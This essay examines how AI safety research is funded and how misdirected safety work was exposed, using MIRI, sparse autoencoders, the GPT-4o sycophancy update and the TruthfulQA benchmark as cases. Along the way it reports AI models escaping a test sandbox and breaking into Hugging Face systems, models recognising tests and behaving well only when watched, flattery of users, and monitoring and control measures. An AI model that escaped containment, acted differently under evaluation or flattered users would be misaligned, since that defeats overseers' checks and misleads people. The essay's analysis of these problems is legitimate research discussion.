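AI safety researchers disagree about which harms matter most. Some mainly want to prevent a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Others work on harm that AI products may already be causing, for example by giving patients false medical advice.

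### Who pays for AI safety research

AI companies pay their own safety researchers from sales and investor capital. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks what donors give and leaves out this in-house spending. Its estimates for 13 donors add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, roughly three times the total for 2025. Some of this money is counted twice because donors also give through one another.

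| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |
| Six others | $32 million | $93 million |

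Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also paying for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year and part of Lightcone Commons, so the field depends on fewer people than the list suggests.

Governments give much less. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of just over £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university researchers awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

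Some investors in safety start-ups are charities. Coefficient Giving expects to put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI and biosecurity companies by the end of 2027. By default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy work might affect.

The Next Web points out that much of the field's money, whether donations or company spending, comes from the same few AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. It has pledged $1 billion over a year across all its causes, including health research, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the foundation's programme on AI model safety will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Researchers on such grants don't have to sell anything, but their funder's stake is worth more when OpenAI's products sell well.

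### What researchers would learn from sales

Mawby, Landes and Manifund all favour sales partly because customers respond sooner than donors do. Manifund estimates that donors take 3 to 12 months, but some are now faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant that the funder approved 12 days after the first conversation. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on its smallest grants.

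Donors who decide faster don't find out any sooner whether the research works, though, and may find out later. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Large, long grants let researchers plan ahead, but they also delay the next renewal. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so fewer people can notice a mistake at the start.

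In an exchange with Orr, Woods objected that customers tell a company whether it has solved their immediate problem, not whether it has made AI safer. Orr replied that, for example, even a good test for detecting when an AI agent can act on its own achieves nothing if nobody adopts it, so its makers have to learn how to work with AI companies. Woods accepted that profit and impact go together better in some companies than in others, but thought the makers of such a test might well feel they were making progress while it measured nothing relevant to a catastrophe.

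A safety tool helps only if it addresses a real danger and somebody uses it. Sales are good evidence of use. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of a nonprofit's tools address the danger they are meant for and 10% find users, while 10% of a company's tools address the danger and 60% find users. If tools that address the danger are no more or less likely to be used than those that don't, 6% of the company's tools both address the danger and find users, compared with 5% of the nonprofit's.

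The comparison changes if unsound tools do harm, for example because their users take risks they would otherwise avoid. In this example, 54% of the company's tools are unsound but in use, compared with 5% of the nonprofit's. If each of those unsound tools does a fifth as much harm as a sound tool does good, the company does more harm than good, while the nonprofit still does some good overall.

Orr and Woods disagree about roughly this question. Orr thinks most new nonprofits have no effect on the problem they want to solve. Woods suspects that most safety companies have no effect at best, and that a typical one slightly increases the danger. The answer probably depends on the product. A company that sells software for finding security holes in AI systems can check its work against holes that attackers actually use, while one that sells a test for AI systems that hide their intentions has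 much less to check it against.

### Dependence on a few funders

A nonprofit with few possible funders has good reason to study what those funders like. It can also lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its research. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund collapsed too, and AI safety projects lost one of their main donors. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the researcher's public statements.

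Manifund also doubts that the field could find enough trusted grantmakers if its funding grew a hundredfold. Coefficient Giving's experience supports this, since it says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Companies can grow without waiting for grantmakers because customers decide for themselves what is worth buying.

But a company that sells safety tools to the makers of the most advanced AI systems has only a handful of possible customers, probably fewer than a nonprofit has possible donors. It also has more reason to please them, since it is supposed to make their systems safe. Manifund therefore makes an exception for watchdogs, which it thinks should probably not take money from the AI companies they watch.

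Mawby and Landes look to a much larger group of customers, the businesses that use AI. They compare AI safety to preventing card fraud. Banks release the stolen money, but shops, payment processors and card networks can all help stop the theft. Similarly, a request to an AI system often passes through several companies' software, and each company could buy a product that checks it. These products would make AI products safer in many ordinary ways, but businesses will mostly pay to stop data leaks or agents that delete their files. The same tools might not work on a far more capable system that was trying to avoid them, just as a detector that catches planted faults might not catch natural ones.

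Mawby and Landes also argue that governments can require companies to use a safety product once one is on the market. This is one of their better arguments, because a legal requirement would create demand for work that benefits outsiders. But the requirement works only if the officials who write it can tell a sound product from an unsound one, so somebody still has to judge the research on its merits.

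Companies may also keep useful findings secret. Mawby and Landes reply that secret research is better than none, if companies bring new people and money into the field and don't just hire researchers away from nonprofits. They point out that companies sometimes give important inventions away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seat belt.

Manifund advises asking who benefits from a project and whether any of them can pay. It says a nonprofit is a better fit for research meant for publication and for work that helps those who can't pay, such as animals. Preventing a catastrophe would benefit almost everyone alive and many people not yet born, so a company could collect payment from at most a few of them. By Manifund's test, research that mainly makes a catastrophe less likely should therefore rely on donations, while a tool that stops a company's AI agents from leaking its data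 should not.

### Would AI safety follow cybersecurity?

Supporters of for-profit AI safety often point to cybersecurity. As breaches became expensive, companies began to spend heavily on protection, and businesses such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. Most of their customers wanted to avoid losses they could see and would have to pay for themselves, rather than to make the world safer.

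Some AI failures now work this way. In July 2026, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

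OpenAI then introduced much stricter monitoring, which it needed to keep developing its models. Customers didn't have to ask for it, and OpenAI says it won't bill them for it. The AI blogger thezvi argued that companies had invested so little in alignment and oversight that their profits were suffering. If so, they have a selfish reason to pay for more of this work.

Lawsuits can add to these costs. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Frequent incidents also help customers judge a monitoring tool by checking whether it would have raised an alarm.

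The commercial incentive to fund safety research is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but the owners' share is at most $1 billion. Research that halved the risk would be worth $10 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the owners, so they would not fund it if it cost $2 billion a year.

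Visible harm at one company also doesn't always make its competitors more careful. Families have sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots. People bought protection from hackers because they were being attacked themselves, but a chatbot's maker can profit from the feature that hurts a user.

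The more AI safety resembles cybersecurity, which companies already pay for, the less it needs donors. If an AI company would have bought a monitoring tool six months later anyway, a grant to develop it only makes the tool available six months sooner. That could still be worth a lot while AI is advancing quickly, but a donor can usually expect to achieve more by funding research that no company is about to buy.

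### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues compared what AI companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias", then had an AI model check the results. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

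The model put each of these papers into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks and model traits after release
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment, mostly before a model's release, and gave little attention to policy or to risks after release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias.

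Strauss and colleagues found that the companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability as a whole than the universities did, 16% compared with 12%, after dividing the credit for papers shared by several institutions. The companies' papers also drew many more citations, so their choice of topics may influence what other researchers study.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers, not just those on safety, for words related to eight areas where they think AI products carry high risks. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of them. The gap between these totals is small, but they hide some larger differences. The table converts the study's counts into papers per 1,000 published.

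| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

For their size, the companies wrote twice as much as the universities about accuracy and about a third as much about misinformation. We would expect this if sales influenced what they studied. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up and may switch to a competitor, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. The evidence is limited, though, because the companies had only 24 papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation after credit was divided.

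The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The companies published about as much as the universities on audits and standards, and on persuasion and flattery, even though a flattering chatbot may keep customers coming back. Keyword searches are also a crude measure. By the study's percentages, only about two-fifths of the papers in the table count as safety and reliability research. A paper could appear under finance just for showing that a model is good at reading company accounts.

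Strauss and colleagues also couldn't count work that companies don't publish. Companies have detailed records of how people use their products and may study harmful effects without telling anyone. The researchers left out *system cards*, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model. They also think Google DeepMind may have been publishing less to protect its competitive position. The companies may know a good deal more about risks after release than their papers suggest, but outsiders couldn't check or use that knowledge.

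The comparison also groups researchers by employer rather than by source of money. Investors as well as customers funded the company researchers, and university researchers can receive company money. The results are consistent with revenue leading researchers to work on customers' problems, but they don't isolate the effect of revenue.

Whether the companies chose the wrong problems depends on which problems one considers real. Strauss and colleagues worry most about harm from products already in use. They think commercial incentives and a preoccupation with human extinction have both drawn researchers away from it. Someone who shares Woods's main concern could welcome the same figures because they show companies doing so much alignment research. But the study's alignment category includes making models helpful and functional as well as harmless, so it combines work that could prevent a catastrophe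 with work that mainly makes a better product.

Grants have also gone disproportionately to testing. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024, which found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. Tests produce results that a grantmaker can see within a year, so grantmakers may prefer them for some of the same reasons companies do.

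Donors have since made very different choices. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do mathematically and scientifically rigorous work on alignment. The 12-day grant will help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Neither project has an obvious customer, so a company that depended on sales would have had trouble starting either one. It isn't yet clear whether they will be useful.

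### What AI safety companies sell

Manifund names Goodfire, Apollo Research and Gray Swan as examples of organisations that sell safety services to AI companies or to businesses that use AI. Goodfire sells interpretability tools for finding out why a model behaves as it does. Apollo tests whether AI systems deceive their developers and offers ways to monitor them. Gray Swan specialises in *red-teaming*, attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.

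The work that Apollo and Goodfire agreed to do at OpenAI in November 2026 gives a better idea of what such services involve. OpenAI chose them and two other organisations, METR and Transluce, as independent assessors with access to some of the material that its own researchers use. Apollo will examine four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training didn't reward models for undermining their developers.
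- Strong tests don't get models to do so.
- Models haven't tried it while working inside OpenAI.
- Monitors would notice if a model were reasoning about it.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months on this and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

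Goodfire will study OpenAI's models during training to help find faults in the training and in the models' alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. An AI company has commercial reasons to want this help, because an unnoticed fault can spoil an expensive training run. The same help could let the company build more powerful models faster, which is one way a useful safety product might add to the danger.

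These projects show that organisations with something to sell can work on questions that matter for preventing a catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence that the market leads anyone to those questions. OpenAI says the assessments also support the commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, so political pressure may explain more of the demand than customers' ordinary needs do. METR, a nonprofit, was chosen alongside the companies and will examine OpenAI's largest current run of *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error.

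It is harder to tell how investment has changed these organisations' research. Apollo and Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, both began as nonprofits and later spun off companies. Manifund reports that both wanted to be able to grow. Apollo's work at OpenAI shows that it still studies deception by AI systems, so its commercial arm has not pushed it out of that field. A proper test would also require knowing which projects an organisation dropped after it raised money, and start-ups have little reason to publicise those.

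Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says founders can easily justify each commercial decision when they make it, but a series of these decisions can put a company on a path that is hard to leave. Many AI companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Manifund thinks this helps a little but gives little legal assurance that the purpose will come first.

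### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI, founded in 2015, is the best-known example of a safety-minded nonprofit that became a commercial success. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to research how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

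*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that share, based on conversations with about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a secondary account of the company's history, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%, often on the oldest equipment.

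The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the group. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team was competing with OpenAI's products for the same chips, and its research would pay off only if much more capable systems arrived. OpenAI had plenty of customers and investors at the time, so the team's shortage of computing power wasn't due to a lack of money. Kahn's sources also blamed internal politics. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and most of the sources said the shortage got worse afterwards. One source said the team had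 been short of computing power from the beginning, which suggests that the failed dismissal was not the whole explanation.

After the team's leaders left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach with much more testing of current models and "a very tight feedback loop". This approach resembles what supporters of revenue recommend, and it fits the concentration on testing that Strauss and colleagues found. It also left less room for research on systems that didn't exist yet.

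Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI has since removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Ropek (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that in February 2026 the company broke up another team that worked on keeping its systems safe and trustworthy, and reassigned its members. Mission statements and team names are weak evidence of what a company does, since the same people may continue similar work elsewhere. The refusals of computing power are stronger evidence, because researchers can't run large experiments without it.

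Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

The figure is the same as in 2023, but it is now a share of only the computing power used to run the monitored models. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of all the computing power it had secured by then to research on future systems. If running the monitored models takes a quarter of OpenAI's computing power today, monitoring them takes another 5%, and that goes to watching current models rather than working out how to control later ones.

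## How quickly has misdirected AI safety research been exposed?

AI safety researchers have seldom publicly abandoned a programme and explained why, so there are only a few cases with known dates to compare. The clearest are a theoretical programme that donors paid for, a method that AI companies paid for but never had to sell, a chatbot fault that users noticed within days, and a flaw that outside researchers found in tests much of the field relied on.

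### A theoretical programme paid for by donors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. After looking into it, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003 (MIRI, 2024).

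From 2013 MIRI concentrated on *agent foundations*, mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. Its main donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found this work unusually hard to judge. In 2016 it arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) reports that the advisers thought the agenda less promising than other safety research. They also agreed that it probably wouldn't help if deep learning, which uses large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. If they were right, the work was misdirected in the strict sense, since every theorem could be correct and still not apply to the systems people build.

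Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because of MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem and the chance that its research would improve. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed the grant and raised it to $3.75 million over three years.

MIRI had meanwhile started a second programme to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on deep learning and would be easier to align. In December 2020 Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that this project had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed, so the idea may have been sensible even though the project failed. MIRI kept a smaller agent foundations team.

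MIRI's leaders took almost four years to reach this verdict, and no single result led them to it. A year earlier, they still described their progress as steady, though they were disappointed with the concrete results. By 2020, they thought the work was moving too slowly to finish before other people built smarter-than-human AI. Outsiders could hardly have told them sooner, because MIRI kept most of the research private and donors had to ask the researchers themselves how it was going.

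MIRI was well funded when it stopped, so lack of money didn't force the decision. It had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and it skipped its usual winter fundraiser. The drug companies with plenty of cash, by contrast, kept testing weak drugs. Some of MIRI's researchers left, but its leaders could give up the programme without closing the institute, which the managers of a company with one drug often can't do.

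MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and in 2023 made policy and public communication its priority. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In December of the following year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, which let it change direction before it knew how many of its research donors would also support its new work.

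MIRI's judgement of the whole field is much more contentious than its judgement of its own project. In the January 2024 announcement, one staff member dissented, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that regulators needed more of it. A reader replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. On this view, slow progress by a small group of like-minded people is weak evidence of what others could do.

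### A method that nobody had to buy

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Interpretability researchers first hoped that each number, or neuron, would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was that a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread".

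A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate these combinations. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a pattern of activations, each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

(size of the error in *x*)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ),

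where every *f* is zero or positive. The second term penalises the SAE for using many patterns at once, so almost every *f* is zero for any given text. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern, or *feature*, is strongest and try to give it a name.

In October 2023 Anthropic showed that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find features that people could understand in a very small model. Researchers elsewhere took up the method, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on it. The companies funded this work as research and had no customers for it. The DeepMind team mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it reproduced the model's activations with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call this a mistake. Their SAEs kept improving on this measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be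 for an SAE to be useful. They think they learned little in the first six months about whether the method would work.

The team then tested SAEs on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a much older and simpler tool. A linear probe adds up the model's raw activations, weighted by values learned from labelled examples, and flags the request if the total is high enough.

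The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected SAEs to do well there because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less affected by accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't learn the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAE was probably losing information that mattered for the task.

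The SAEs did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, so a detector could have told them apart by formatting alone. The team fixed this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

Other tests had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a good simple method to compare against. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more convincing. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind worked on both sets of tests, so the two sets were not fully independent.

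About a year and a half after Anthropic's first SAE results, DeepMind's team decided to do less research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team kept them as a tool for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. The researchers give no sign that a budget cut or an unhappy customer prompted the change, and they moved on to other interpretability work at DeepMind.

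Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the test with harmful requests was a poor one. Even an SAE that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not beat a linear probe at this task, so he takes the result as evidence more about where interpretability is useful than about SAEs. Nanda replied that the decision wasn't based on this test alone. Several other uses had failed, SAEs had turned out to miss or distort some concepts, and the few successes seemed rather contrived. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find something they do well.

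Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since tested the method more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features SAEs should find, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but this test avoids Marks's objection because it measures how well SAEs do exactly what researchers built them to do.

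Even the problem that SAEs were supposed to solve is now in dispute. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it simply detects pointed things, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

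If Cammarata is right, much of the work on SAEs was misdirected from the start, because even a perfect SAE would be untangling something that wasn't tangled. Nanda doubts that knowing what single neurons do would give a complete picture, since a neuron that is harmless on its own could be part of a harmful plan when it fires with another. Cammarata works for Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the optimistic answer.

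Anthropic, where the excitement about SAEs began, took longer to change course. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had spent the past year moving away from its long-standing aim of explaining a network's mechanisms completely. The team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that a full explanation had proved difficult. The others are that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Because these other reasons concern the models themselves, Anthropic's change of priorities is weaker evidence than DeepMind's tests that the earlier work was on the wrong track.

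One of the team's newer methods, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into ordinary sentences. It trains one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words and another to recover the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors of its models on similar tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

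### A fault that users noticed

OpenAI exposed a much larger mistake in four days, with the help of its users. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI had added to its training signals. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the ratings weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

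OpenAI made the same mistake in its checks before release. The model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

This fits the definition of misdirected work quite well. The update was supposed to make ChatGPT more helpful, but the part that achieved its aim of winning more approval made it less helpful.

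Users rated one answer at a time, and a flattering answer can seem good on its own. Once the update reached everyone, people posted their strangest examples online, which made the pattern of flattery obvious. OpenAI was responding to public complaints more than to lost income. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, and four days was too short for many paying users to reach their next monthly bill.

Only the extreme version of the fault came to light this quickly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, had already shown that several leading chatbots tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and that training on human preferences was probably part of the cause. Companies kept selling chatbots with a milder form of the problem, and some customers liked it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained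 about losing the older model's warmth that the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

### Safety tests that mostly measured ability

Researchers, companies and donors often judge safety work by *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything separate from a model's general ability.

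They took the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one measure of ability. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and checked how closely the two rankings agreed. With *n* models, and with *D* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the usual measure of agreement is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *D*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

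Spearman's ρ equals 1 when models rank in the same order on two tests. If there are five models and only the last two swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could have raised its score just by building a more capable model, then presented this as progress on safety. A higher score might still reflect a real improvement, since a model that knows more may well mislead people less. But AI companies were going to make their models more capable anyway, so a donor who paid for higher scores on such a benchmark probably achieved very little.

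TruthfulQA had appeared in 2021, about three years earlier. The mistake was less obvious then because larger models tended to do worse on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues found the problem by comparing existing scores, which they could have done as soon as enough models had been tested. Neither sales nor grant renewals had exposed it.

Benchmark designers have since tried to measure safety separately from ability. MASK, which Ren and others released in 2025, tests whether a model lies. It establishes what the model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else and checks whether its answer contradicts that belief. Knowing more facts doesn't help a model pass, and the larger models the team tested knew more but were no more honest.

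More capable models have also begun to do well on safety tests by recognising that they are being tested. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team found the activations associated with this recognition and suppressed them, and the rate rose to about 8%. A direction that the team derived from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well for this as SAEs did.

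Some researchers now test their methods on models with a known fault. In one exercise that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to find it without being told what it was. Such tests show clearly, within days or weeks, whether a method found the fault. But a method that finds planted goals may miss natural ones, just as the payment fault detector found planted faults but missed natural ones.

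### What exposed the mistakes

| Work | Who paid | Time until it was exposed | What changed minds |
|---|---|---:|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Donors | Almost 4 years | Its leaders' view that progress was too slow |
| SAEs at Google DeepMind | The company, with no customers for the method | About 1½ years | A simpler method that worked better |
| GPT-4o update | Investors and customers | 4 days | Users' public complaints |
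| TruthfulQA as a measure of safety | Various | About 3 years | Comparison with general ability |

The GPT-4o update had all three things that make detection quick: frequent evidence, a fault that users could see, and a company that could immediately restore the old model. The rest of the work was aimed partly or mainly at harms that hadn't happened yet, so no customer could have noticed that it wasn't helping.

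Grant review did better at spotting a problem early. Open Philanthropy's advisers saw the likely flaw in agent foundations in 2016, and AI has since advanced through deep learning, as they feared. But no experiment could test their argument at the time, and the donor had other reasons to keep funding the work, so it continued despite the warning.

Comparing a method with a simple alternative exposed the problem with SAEs, and Ren and colleagues similarly compared safety scores with ability. A detector that catches 95% of harmful requests is less impressive if another catches 99% with far less compute. Researchers can make such comparisons in weeks, without a customer or a new grant round. But they need a task that somebody can score today, which MIRI's theory never had.

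Simple methods may also stop working later. Reading a model's written reasoning is an easy way to monitor it now, but Lindsey expects this to reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A method that works less well today could then become necessary. Present-day tests can favour the wrong method, too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss lies told without that explicit instruction.

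These four cases can't show which funding source exposes mistakes sooner. We know about them because somebody admitted a failure or published a critical test, so they leave out misdirected work that nobody has noticed and projects that companies dropped quietly. The times are also hard to compare. GPT-4o's four days start with the release of one product update, while the other times start with a whole programme, method or benchmark. Counting from Sharma and colleagues' warning would make GPT-4o's time about a year and a half.

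None of these cases involves the kind of company Mawby and Landes recommend, a start-up that depends on selling a safety product. DeepMind's researchers had a secure employer and no customers for SAEs, and OpenAI was selling a chatbot. The cases therefore don't test Mawby and Landes's prediction that such a start-up would find its mistakes sooner.

### Would outsiders have noticed sooner?

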